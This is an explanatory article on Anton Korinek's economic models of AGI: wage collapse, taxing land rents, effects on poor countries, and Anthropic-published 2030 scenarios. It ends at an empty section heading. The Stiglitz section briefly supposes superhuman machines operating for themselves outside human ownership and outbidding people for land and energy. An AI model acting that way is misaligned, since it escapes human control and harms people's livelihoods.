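# Anton Korinek on AGI, the fall of wages and how to share income

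## Korinek's question and his first answer, with Joseph Stiglitz

Anton Korinek is an economist who studies what would happen to wages and incomes if machines could do the work people do now. Most households live on pay, and governments depend on it too. Korinek told Sablik (2025), in *Anton Korinek*, an interview for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that probably more than two thirds of tax revenue comes from labor income. He asks what could replace that income if labor lost most of its value. He has in mind a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can perform all the tasks humans can, or with transformative AI, a broader term for AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. AGI would be one example of transformative AI, but Korinek notes that many powerful systems short of AGI could together have the same effect.

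Korinek grew up in Austria, took his doctorate at Columbia University in 2007 and at first worked on financial crises. He turned to AI around 2015, when neural networks were improving quickly and the birth of his first child made the subject more personal for him. Since 2018 he has taught at the University of Virginia, where he is a professor in both the economics department and the Darden School of Business.

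He also works for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He joined its outside council of economic advisers in 2025, according to *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* (Hendrick, 2025). The company then hired him for its new research arm, the Anthropic Institute, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on March 11, 2026. Anthropic did not announce a formal title, but said that Korinek, on leave from the University of Virginia, would lead an effort within its Economic Research team on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. He was still leading that research in September, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026).

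The post gives him a stake in the subject. Anthropic sells the technology whose effects he studies, it gains when people believe the technology will be powerful, and some of the taxes he discusses would fall on companies like it. His two papers with Joseph Stiglitz predate his connection to Anthropic, but Korinek, Jones and colleagues published their scenarios for the US economy, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), through the Anthropic Institute, with a note that the views are their own.

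### Land, labor and machines

Korinek takes the question seriously because of his reading of economic history, which focuses on what was scarce in each period. Before industrialization, it was land. When someone found a better way to farm, the population grew until it had used up the gain, because the supply of land could not grow with it. Most people stayed near subsistence, as Thomas Malthus described in 1798, and wealth went to landowners. With industrialization, people could build more machines and technology improved year after year, while the number of workers grew much more slowly. Labor became the scarce input, so wages rose.

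AI could end the scarcity of labor. If a firm can get more labor by building another server farm or robot, competition pushes a worker's wage toward the cost of a machine that can do the same job.

Scarcity was only part of what made workers richer. According to Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, living standards and even life expectancy fell early in the Industrial Revolution, before living standards rose roughly tenfold. Labor laws, unions and social insurance came late, often against the resistance of factory owners. Industry happened to favor unskilled workers and to gather them in large plants, where unions could organize them. Korinek and Stiglitz call the result an "Age of Labor". They argue that it required both a particular kind of technology and a political response, and that no economic law guarantees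 either will last.

A bakery can illustrate the terms used in the argument. If it has $100 left after paying for flour and power, and $60 of that goes to the bakers, the labor share is 60 percent, about the same as in the United States. The ovens are capital, meaning produced means of production, and the owner can always order more. The corner plot under the shop is a fixed factor because nobody can make another one. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one percent. Gas and electric ovens replace each other easily, so their σ is high. An oven is a poor replacement for a baker, so σ between them is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, each input's share of income stays the same however much of it there is.

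### When progress can leave nobody worse off

Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate at Columbia, wrote the first of the two papers with Korinek for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference in September 2017. It appeared as a working paper that December and later as a book chapter. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) begin by criticizing fellow economists for saying that technology can make everybody better off without saying how. Their standard is the Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. They apply it to broad groups, such as workers and entrepreneurs, because a good invention usually ruins some competitor and so would almost never meet the standard for every individual.

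Korinek and Stiglitz start with an imaginary insurance market, where people could buy cover against automation before knowing whether they would be workers or inventors. People would buy it, and when the machines came, the contracts would require the winners to pay the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore see compensation as doing what a complete market would have done, and think people who oppose it in the name of free markets have misunderstood what an ideal market would do. No such insurance exists because people do not live long enough to have bought it before anyone thought of AI, nobody can write a contract about an invention that has yet to be made, and the inventors who would have to sell the policies know more about the risk than the buyers.

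Without the insurance, much depends on what redistribution costs. If a government can move money at no cost and markets otherwise work well, progress can always make everyone better off, because there is more to share, but it will not necessarily do so. Workers who receive nothing have good reason to resist the machines, and Korinek and Stiglitz call the Luddites' response rational. If redistribution wastes too much money, there may be no way to compensate workers fully. Some economists think this is the case. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt it, because a government can also change patent terms, competition law and other rules that shape incomes before tax, but they admit they cannot rule it out.

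When markets work badly, the result can be worse, with an invention reducing what society can attain even if redistribution is free. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farming before the Great Depression. Better methods drove crop prices down, farmers lost their capital and could not borrow to move to the cities, and city factories lost their rural customers. Private inventors may also choose inventions that profit them but do society greater harm, as in some high-frequency trading. Korinek and Stiglitz do not think either problem is specific to AI.

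Inequality then grows through two channels, and the first is the surplus that innovators earn. Where few people have the skill to innovate, or a patent keeps rivals out, this surplus exceeds the cost of innovating. The excess is a rent, which is income beyond what was needed to get people to innovate, so taxing it should not discourage them. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that Bill Gates would have worked and invested much as he did even if he had known in advance that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. That is plausible, but they don't measure it.

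The other channel is a change in wages and other factor prices, which affects people who had no part in the invention. Software that reads X-rays may lower the pay of radiologists, while demand for AI has raised the pay of computer scientists. People who own anything used alongside the new machines also gain, though they did nothing to earn it.

### A model in which machines replace workers

To follow this second channel they build a small model. Output Y comes from capital K and labor, and labor is the plain sum of human labor H and machine labor M:

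Y = F(K, H + M)

Adding H and M together makes them perfect substitutes, which is the strongest assumption in the model. (Korinek's later work with Donghyun Suh has machines learn one task after another instead.) F has constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output, and with competitive markets the wage w and the return on capital r exactly use up what the economy produces:

Y = w(H + M) + rK

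Now add one unit of machine labor. Output rises by w, and the machine's owner collects w. Nothing is left over, so the changes in everybody else's income must cancel out:

(H + M)·Δw + K·Δr = 0

Labor is now more plentiful relative to capital, so the wage falls and the return on capital rises. At the margin, the owners of capital gain exactly what existing labor loses.

That is the immediate effect, before anyone has built more capital. But a higher return encourages investment. If conventional capital grows in step with the enlarged labor force, each worker, human or machine, ends up with as much equipment as before, and in the simplest case the wage returns to its old level. The economy can then keep growing just by accumulating machines and capital, since it can produce both. Human workers are no poorer in absolute terms, but their share of total income falls toward zero. The capital stock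 may take a long time to adjust, and Korinek and Stiglitz cite work by Andrew Berg and colleagues in which this takes decades.

If production also requires a fixed factor such as land, real wages fall and do not recover. As machines and capital multiply, competition for the same amount of land raises rents, and landowners collect the gains.

The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers. The economy starts with an income of 100, half of which goes to labor, and the elasticity of substitution between labor and the other inputs is 1. Machines then double the labor force. In the last row, land receives 20 of the original 100, and capital grows until its return is back to normal.

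| | Output | Human pay | Machine earnings | Capital and land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| At once | 141 | 35 | 35 | 71 |
| Capital has grown, no fixed factor | 200 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Capital has grown, land is fixed | 164 | 41 | 41 | 82 (land: 33) |

The human share of income is about a quarter in each of the last three rows, but what people can buy with their pay differs a good deal. A falling labor share alone is therefore poor evidence that workers are getting poorer.

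In the last row, human workers have lost 9 and landowners have gained almost 13, so a tax of 9 on land, paid to the workers, would restore their old income and still leave landowners better off. The tax would not reduce production, because it does not change the amount of land. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore conclude that even machines that replace workers outright can bring a Pareto improvement, so long as the government can tax such rents. In the short run, it could similarly tax capital installed before the machines arrived, provided it can distinguish that capital from new capital, which a tax would discourage. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that this distinction is hard to make in practice.

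Achieving this result is difficult for a government, which has to identify the scarce factor, separate the rent of bare land from the return on what someone has built there, collect the tax from owners who are growing richer and more influential, and pass the money on. Korinek and Stiglitz treat the politics as beyond their scope, but they warn that innovators may use their wealth to resist redistribution, and that once machines are clever enough, the rich may see little point in paying for other people's schooling.

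Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, who discussed the paper at the conference, addresses this weak point, though not the model itself. In his companion chapter, *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he looks for countries where citizens already do little work and live on transfers, and finds Qatar and Brunei. Foreign workers do much of the labor there, which in economic terms is not so different from relying on robots. Both are stable monarchies whose rulers can buy off opponents. He argues that Norway is a less reassuring precedent than it looks, since it would be rich without oil. In the abstract, he adds that corruption may make large-scale redistribution impractical. Two small oil states that were never governed by a broad middle class are weak evidence of what an established democracy would do. Still, the objection identifies a gap in the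 model, which shows that there is enough money but does not address who would control it.

Cowen also points out that automation makes goods cheaper, so a person who loses a job to a robot gains something as a consumer. The model already counts this gain, because it measures wages in goods. The gain is larger for people who spend heavily on things that machines make, and smaller for people who spend heavily on housing. Korinek and Stiglitz note that even workers whose wages stay the same can lose if richer people outbid them for homes near a city center. Cowen largely agrees with them about what would be scarce. He expects energy and possibly land to limit production, and suggests giving everyone some land or shares in a national wealth fund.

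### Unemployment, and a return of Malthus

The analysis so far assumes that everyone who wants a job has one, at whatever wage the market sets. Korinek and Stiglitz reject the fallacy that the number of jobs is fixed, but they see two reasons why machines might still cause unemployment.

Wages might not fall. In efficiency wage theory, employers pay more than they must because pay affects effort. Workers who watch the owners grow rich may see a pay cut as unfair and work less hard, so firms keep wages up and hire fewer people. The theory also applies to very low wages. If a person's work is worth less than the cost of food and shelter, no employer can hire them at the market wage, because they could not live on it and stay productive.

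The economy may also adjust too slowly, with jobs disappearing faster than people can find or train for new ones. Korinek and Stiglitz again use the farm crisis as their example, saying it took the Second World War to move workers into the cities and retrain them. The two mechanisms can reinforce each other, since ideas about fair pay tend to lag behind the market. They don't estimate how many people either mechanism would put out of work.

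Korinek and Stiglitz add that if people also get meaning from having a job, subsidizing jobs may serve them better than handing out cash. Cowen is doubtful, because status is harder to redistribute than money and a job that everyone recognizes as make-work may lower a person's standing.

The paper ends with a scenario that Korinek and Stiglitz call somewhat speculative, in which superhuman machines operate for themselves and people cannot or do not assert ownership over them. The machines need land and energy to run and multiply, and the technology for making more of them improves quickly, while human biology hardly changes. They bid up the price of scarce resources until people can afford fewer and fewer children. As a defense, Korinek and Stiglitz propose giving people permanent rights to some land and energy and forbidding them to sell those rights, a kind of human "reservation". The scenario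 depends on people not owning the machines. If people do own them, the machines' earnings are somebody's income, and the problem is again how to share it.

### Countries that live by cheap labor

A tax on land or windfalls redistributes income within one country. In their 2021 paper, Korinek and Stiglitz ask what happens when the winners and losers live under different governments.

They picture a poor country whose only asset is labor. It makes labor-intensive goods, textiles for instance, and sells them to rich countries in exchange for things like food. Rich countries combine these goods with capital, and world output is Y = K^α · L^(1−α), where 1 − α is the share of income that goes to raw labor. AI raises α, which means that capital takes over a slice of what labor used to do. For a small rise in α, the wage changes in proportion to

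(1 − α)·ln k − 1

where k is capital per worker, measured so that firms start to adopt the new technology when k passes 1. The first term is the gain from higher productivity. The −1 is the displacement of labor. If labor's share is one half, displacement wins until capital per worker reaches about 7.4 times the level at which adoption first pays. Over that whole range the world grows richer and wages fall. And for this country the wage is also its export price, so the nation as a whole becomes poorer in absolute terms. If its people live near subsistence to begin with, the loss may push them below it.

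As in the earlier paper, workers can gain over time. If the model has only capital and labor, and long-run interest rates do not change, capital accumulates until labor is better off than before. Korinek and Stiglitz share this result with Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning. It is no longer guaranteed if production also needs a scarce third input, such as land or minerals. Countries that export raw materials could also be hurt if AI lets factories use less oil or ore.

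In the longer term, poor countries may lose the route out of poverty that South Korea and its neighbors took, which was to start with cheap labor, export simple manufactures and move up from there. When a factory employs hardly anyone, low wages are no reason to build it abroad. Cowen makes the same forecast and suspects that the biggest effects on income distribution may be between countries. He also offers a partial counterexample. Cheap mobile phones have done a great deal for African economies that had no part in making them, so a country can gain from what it buys even if it loses export sales. In places that never had many export factories, that gain could exceed the loss. Korinek and Stiglitz are unsure how far and how fast any of this will go, and expect some countries, including China, to gain overall.

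The losing countries have no one to compensate them. Their own governments have little to tax, because much of the economy is informal and the gains have gone to companies and landowners abroad. No world body can tax those winners and send the money across borders, and voters who accept redistribution at home are much less willing to pay for it in distant countries. In the same paper, Korinek and Stiglitz write that they would greatly welcome the universal basic income that many people in the technology industry favor if "universal" meant everyone in the world.

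## What theory says about wages as machines learn every task

In Korinek's model with Stiglitz, machines can do any worker's job from the start. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) instead has machines learn one task after another, and so can follow the wage on the way to AGI. The numbers below come from the March 2024 version; the National Bureau of Economic Research lists no revision.

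Korinek and Suh divide human work into very small tasks that never change. They rank the tasks by complexity, which is roughly the computing power a machine needs to do them. People can do all the tasks. Machines can do every task up to a level called the automation index, which rises exponentially, as computing power has done. If the human brain has a limit, there is a hardest task, and AGI arrives on the date the index reaches it. If the brain has no limit, there are always some harder tasks that only people can do, though fewer each year.

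Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K capital, L labor and A productivity. While labor is scarce, output is

Y = A · [K^((σ−1)/σ) · Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) · (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Firms spread capital evenly over the tasks machines can do, and labor evenly over the rest. The elasticity σ is below 1, so tasks substitute poorly for one another. Labor is scarce and earns more than capital as long as Φ is below K/(K + L), capital's share of all inputs. Above that threshold, too few tasks are left that only people can do, and some workers take up tasks that machines can also do. A worker and a unit of capital are then interchangeable, so output is A(K + L) and each earns A. Korinek and Suh call this a wage collapse, though A need not be near zero. The threshold does not depend on σ, so workers lose their premium at the same point however poorly tasks substitute for one another.

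Suppose there is one unit each of capital and labor, A is 1 and σ is 0.5. The formula shrinks to Y = 1/(Φ² + (1 − Φ)²), and gives these results:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Return on capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 30% | 1.72 | 1.46 | 0.27 | 84% |
| 40% | 1.92 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 69% |
| 50% or more | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

The wage rises by almost half and then loses the whole gain, while output doubles. Two effects produce this rise and fall. When 30 percent of tasks are automated, each automated task has 3.3 units of capital and each human task has only 1.4 units of labor. Giving one more task to the plentiful capital gets much more of it done, and because the tasks depend on each other, this makes the remaining human work more valuable. Economists call this the productivity effect. The displacement effect works against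 it, because the same workers crowd into fewer tasks and each extra hour there is worth less. At 50 percent, every task has two units of input, whether machines or people do it, so automating another one gains nothing and the productivity effect disappears.

With more capital, the wage climbs higher and falls faster. Korinek and Suh also model an economy with ten units of capital per unit of labor and σ at 0.2. The wage rises to almost seven times its starting level by the time machines can do about 82 percent of tasks, then drops by about 85 percent before they can do 91 percent. Even decades of rising pay in such an economy would not show that workers are safe.

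### The race between automation and saving

So far the amount of capital has been held fixed. As in the model with Stiglitz, though, a higher return on capital leads people to build more of it, which makes labor scarce again. If there is a hardest task, saving cannot keep wages up, because after AGI no tasks are left that only people can do. If there is no hardest task, the outcome depends on whether automation or capital grows faster. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's plain-language summary, warns that wages may fall if automation goes too quickly, even if machines never learn everything.

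In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can fall if automation outpaces the growth of capital. Once machines do nearly everything, capital can grow in the long run at a rate of (A − ρ − δ)/η, where A is output per unit of capital, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the rate at which capital wears out and η measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. With the values they choose, the rate is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 18 percent a year.

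If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages grow by about 2 percent a year. Faster automation helps at first, and wages grow fastest, at 18 percent, when the human share shrinks by 9 percent a year. Past that point capital cannot keep up. At 12 percent, wage growth is down to 12 percent, and above 18 percent the wage collapses. (Korinek and Suh state that between 9 and 18 percent labor's share of income approaches one. This looks like a slip, since wages there grow more slowly than output, so the share must go to zero.)

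The theory implies that these thresholds exist, but their size depends on the chosen numbers, above all on A. Setting A to 0.5 means that capital in a fully automated economy produces half its own value every year. If A were 0.3, wages would grow fastest at 4 percent and collapse above 8 percent.

Korinek and Suh then simulate four futures. Each begins with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and workers receiving 66 percent of income.

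In the business-as-usual scenario, the human share of tasks shrinks by 1 percent a year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, wages grow almost as fast, and labor's share of income falls slightly, much as it has in recent decades.

If AGI arrives in 20 years, wages grow slightly for a while, then collapse before machines have learned every task. Output ends up growing by 18 percent a year. If AGI arrives in five years, wages collapse after about three years. Wages fall from about 1.40, the level implied by the starting values, to a floor of 0.5, so workers lose nearly two thirds of their initial pay.

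The fourth simulation models a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of tasks to people, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse about as early as in the five-year case, but continued saving builds up enough capital to make labor scarce again around year 9. Wages then rise above the floor and keep growing. A collapse can therefore be temporary, though people who live on wages still have to get through those years.

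Korinek and Suh took their assumed timelines of 20 and five years from the predictions of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the model cannot test whether he is right. Korinek and colleagues later used the paper as one benchmark for their most extreme scenario for the US economy.

The simulations also assume that firms can immediately move existing capital to newly automated tasks, but a real firm cannot turn its desks into AI chips. Korinek and Suh therefore consider a case in which a batch of tasks suddenly becomes automatable but requires computing equipment that nobody has built. Wages do not change at first, because people still do the work. They fall as firms install the equipment, then rise again once people have left those tasks altogether. There may thus be a delay between AI becoming able to do tasks and wages changing.

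### Land, research and limits on automation

As in the model with Stiglitz, adding a fixed factor such as land hurts workers, even in the business-as-usual scenario that otherwise looks safe for them. Korinek and Suh give land 10 percent of income and keep the same slow pace of automation. Wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 labor is no longer scarce. As capital accumulates on the same amount of land, its return falls until nobody wants to add more. Automation continues and eventually overtakes the capital stock, which has stopped growing. The wage ends at ρ + δ, the lowest return at which people will maintain their capital. With the chosen numbers this is 0.14, compared with a floor of 0.5 without land. The result holds however long the tail of human tasks is, provided machines keep learning and nothing else raises productivity.

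Automated research could do that. In the baseline, A never changes. Korinek and Suh also consider research as a set of tasks, of which machines can do a share Γ, and let θ measure how much existing knowledge helps people find more. It is negative if ideas get harder to find. Growth then accelerates without limit once

Γ / ((1 − Φ)(1 − θ)) > 1

If machines do a fifth of research, they have to do more than 80 percent of ordinary production to reach this point when θ is 0, and more than 90 percent when θ is −1. Capital creates the loop because research raises productivity, some of the higher output is invested in more machines, and some of those machines do research. Taken literally, the model implies that output becomes infinite on a definite date, which economists call a singularity. For the proof, Korinek and Suh rely on Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative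 AI*. They assume a constant saving rate, capital that never wears out and a σ of 1.

This helps workers, because the wage never falls below A and A is now growing explosively. Wages would recover even after a collapse and go on rising, although labor's share of income would keep shrinking.

The loop may not need much automation outside AI itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Ideas get harder to find, but growth still explodes if this exchange of technology and the money from higher output together make up for it. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, a singularity comes within six years if machines do all software research and only 5 percent of research tasks elsewhere. Bottlenecks do not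 prevent it if machines learn further tasks fast enough.

No economy can produce an infinite amount, and Korinek and Suh expect scarce resources to end the explosion at some point. They do not combine their two extensions of the model, one of which adds land and the other research. Land lowers the wage and research raises it, so the model does not show whether wages would rise or fall in a real economy, which has both.

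Society can also keep some work for people. Korinek calls positions such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic jobs", because people may want humans to hold them long after machines could do them equally well. He is not sure these jobs would last. If AI judges were plainly fairer, it might be hard to defend keeping biased human ones, and people may one day be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one.

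A government could go further and slow automation everywhere. Korinek and Suh imagine a planner who cares only about wage growth and faces AGI in 20 years. The planner does nothing until year 14, then lets the human share of tasks shrink by only 9 percent a year, and wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost 100 percent of what it could have produced. If the government could tax even a small part of that output and hand it out, people would be better off receiving the transfer and letting wages collapse. The model also has only one country, so it doesn't account for a rival that does not slow down.

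### New jobs and human services

The usual objection to this is that people have always found new jobs. Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told the story of David Ricardo in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Ricardo first welcomed the machines of the Industrial Revolution, then feared they would take the jobs of his day. They did, but the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is now higher than at any time except a peak in 2000. Automated goods became cheap, and people spent the savings on services.

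Korinek and Suh reply that a new job is a new combination of old tasks. A podcaster talks, listens and edits, all of which people did before there were podcasts. Once machines can do every small task, they can do any new job as soon as somebody invents it. This argument is convincing for the world after AGI, since it follows almost directly from the definition of AGI. It is weaker for the years before, because the model also fixes how much each task matters. If new jobs used more of the tasks that are hard for machines, wages could hold up longer.

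History is little guide to full automation either. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI and Korinek's co-author on the growth survey, pointed out to Patel that no product has yet been fully automated. Even in American computers and electronics, about half of the value along the whole supply chain goes to labor.

Imas makes a better argument, that people may value human involvement for its own sake. Machines might do a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, while patients pay extra for a person to deliver the news. Imas and colleagues asked people how much of their own money they would pay for an art print. They offered much more for a print by a person than for one by AI when only one copy existed. With 500 copies, offers for the human print fell a lot, while offers for the AI print did not change. This supports the view that buyers value a connection with the artist,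 but it also suggests that the premium shrinks when many people share the same work. A tutor could keep this premium more easily than a designer whose work sells thousands of copies.

Wages would depend on how people divide their spending between machine-made goods and human work. If people soon have all the machine-made goods they want, they will spend the rest of their money on other people's work, and labor could keep a large share of income. Trammell doubts this will happen. A Mongolian centuries ago might have predicted that once machines made everything, people would have all the yurts and yogurt they could use and would spend their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Imas agrees that this could happen again, but says economists can't tell because, for most services, nobody has measured how much more people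 would pay to have a human provide them.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, includes human services in his own model of AGI. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he distinguishes bottleneck work, which must keep increasing for the economy to grow, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy, food and science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, the arts and, Restrepo suggests, academic economics may be supplementary.

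Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If people alone did any of it, that part would stay the same size while everything else grew, and would limit economic growth. A worker's wage then equals the value of what the computing power needed to do her job could produce elsewhere. People may still do supplementary work without machines, but their pay has the same ceiling, because above it a machine would be cheaper.

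The ceiling assumes that enough computing power can make up for any lack of human touch. Restrepo asks whether anyone would deny sick children a better diagnosis because it came from a machine. Probably no one would, but no amount of computing power can turn an AI print into one that a person made. Where buyers care that a person made the product, as in Imas's experiment, the ceiling does not apply.

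As computing power grows without bound, the labor share goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers, which makes those computers equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. They would add very little to the computing power of eight billion people. But Restrepo also cites a long-run limit of 10^54, at which human brains would supply a negligible share of the total.

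Restrepo sounds more optimistic about wages than Korinek and Suh, but their models agree more than that suggests. In Restrepo's model, total pay after AGI is at least as high as before it, because a group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they did earlier. His economy before AGI has no computing power, so the comparison is with people working alone. In Korinek and Suh's model, people working alone earn A, and the wage never falls below A. Workers do lose the premium they earn while machines do some tasks and still need people for the others, and that premium is most of their pay in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Restrepo's guarantee fails if production needs land or minerals, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. He thinks this matters less than it might, because AGI would help people find more land and energy.

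In Restrepo's model, what happens to wages during the transition depends on whether automation is limited by computing power or by algorithms. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only when it pays, workers move to other work gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but the algorithms don't exist yet, each breakthrough can cut pay suddenly, and workers whose last task is automated always lose out.

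Restrepo also rejects explosive growth. When AI does science, output grows faster than computing power, but at a steady rate. In his formula, wages grow too, because each worker's output rises with technology. His result differs from that of Davidson and colleagues because the two models make different assumptions about computing power. Restrepo fixes its growth in advance, so a richer economy cannot speed it up by buying more chips. Davidson and colleagues let higher output pay for more research, which is one of the two feedback loops that make growth explode in their model.

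### Who becomes poor

Korinek and Suh's baseline model has one representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital. When the wage collapses, this household loses as a worker but gains more as an owner. In the example with one unit of each input, its income rises from 1.72 to 2 while its wage falls from 1.46 to 1. Nobody becomes poor, and the outcome is the best the economy could achieve.

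Korinek and Suh also consider an extension in which workers differ in skill. Those whose hardest task is below the automation index earn only A, while the rest may earn more and more. If there is no limit to how hard tasks can be, a tiny group's pay can end up rising without limit while almost everyone else earns A. The extension does not model who owns the machines, so it does not show how many people would have no capital and live on wages alone.

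## What calibrated scenarios, surveys and job data show

Korinek and Suh describe an abstract economy on its way to AGI. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published a model of the US economy that runs only to 2030. They calibrated it by taking what numbers they could from data and choosing the rest. They present a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario, but do not offer them as predictions or assign them probabilities.

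### How a scenario is built

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62 percent of workers. The rest do mostly physical work, such as construction, cooking and driving. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive group. The division is rough, since registered nurses fall in the cognitive group, yet Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive website based on the model, gives nursing as an example of a less exposed job that displaced coders might move to.

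Each scenario starts from a set of assumptions about AI in 2030:

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can do or assist with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

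Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent depending on the scenario. In the extreme scenario, that share equals about half of all cognitive work.

The modest values are close to what researchers have measured. For example, about half of the conversations in the Claude app already look like automation, and new tasks have replaced about half of the tasks lost to machines in recent decades. The extreme values are assumptions about how far and how fast AI could advance.

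In these scenarios, firms need fewer cognitive workers as AI takes over tasks. Wages in those jobs would have to fall for everyone to keep working, but each year they fall only half of the remaining way. Firms therefore stop replacing people who quit and, if that is not enough, lay others off. Laid-off workers also look for jobs outside their own group, but in normal times that search is only 17 percent as effective as searching within it, an estimate based on how often Americans who find a job switch groups. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one. They reason that managers and professionals switch less often than sales and office workers, and that switching gets harder when many people try at once. AI has not displaced enough workers for anyone to check these numbers.

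### Results for 2030

The table compares each scenario with an economy without AI that grows by 2 percent a year.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
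| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment is more than a fifth lower than in mid-2026, and almost 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Physical workers do well because their work has become scarce. For instance, if AI speeds up building designs and permits, there is more construction work, which still requires people.

Total labor income hardly changes in the extreme scenario. Suppose the economy without AI produces 100, of which workers receive 60. In the extreme scenario it produces about 132 and workers receive 45 percent, or about 60. Capital income rises from 40 to about 73, so owners of capital receive the whole gain. Among workers, the cognitive group's pay drops from about 37 to 26, while the other group's pay rises from about 23 to 34.

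This is consistent with the wage collapse that Korinek and Suh derive for an economy close to full automation, because in the extreme scenario most work still needs people, including all physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, and they stop at 2030 largely for that reason. If robots became able to do physical work soon afterward, wages could fall after the 34 percent gain.

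The average wage also depends on how quickly investors supply more capital when its return rises. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the price of renting it, and under that assumption the average wage rises in all three scenarios. In the extreme scenario, it is 9.7 percent higher than without AI, but it would be 9.2 percent lower if capital grew by only 1 percent. They acknowledge that 3 percent is more than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but choose it because firms can build computing capacity in a year or two and raise money for it worldwide.

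In the extreme scenario, the speed at which wages adjust determines whether cognitive workers lose mainly through lower pay or through unemployment. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages made just a tenth of the needed adjustment each year, those who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI, but 24 percent would be unemployed.

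The real outcome could be worse than the model's because of several factors it leaves out. The model has no slumps in demand, so people who lose their jobs and spend less do not cause further layoffs. It also omits politics, recessions, financial crises and catastrophic risks from AI. In the model, workers who switch groups immediately earn the full wage of their new group, but in reality people who change occupation usually take a pay cut.

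Growth could be faster than the model allows. In the model's extreme scenario, automated research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because research still needs physical work and new ideas do not speed up automation. The model therefore cannot produce the explosive growth that Korinek found with Davidson and others. According to Anthropic, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the model takes the results of that improvement as given.

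Economists who commented on a draft disagreed about the range of scenarios. Some considered the extreme one a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Some doubted that employment in exposed occupations would shrink at all.

### What Americans expect

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Korinek and colleagues. It asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. It also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a job in a new occupation.

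The typical respondent expects AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030 and expects people to use it for 40 percent of what it can do. Opinions vary widely. For example, 39 percent expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent think it never will.

Korinek and colleagues then ran the model on the answers of each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. In the median result, GDP is 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment is 4.6 percent. Respondents did not forecast either figure themselves. The result is close to the substantial scenario, partly because Korinek and colleagues used that scenario's values for everything they had not asked about.

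The answers also depend heavily on the wording. Answers about the eight tasks imply that the median worker in a cognitive occupation expects AI to be capable of 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When the same workers are asked about their own working hours, their median answer is 27 percent. That would be about 17 percent of all work in the economy, less than even the modest scenario assumes. The survey shows what people expect and how much they disagree, but it is not evidence about which scenario will happen.

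### How much compensation would cost

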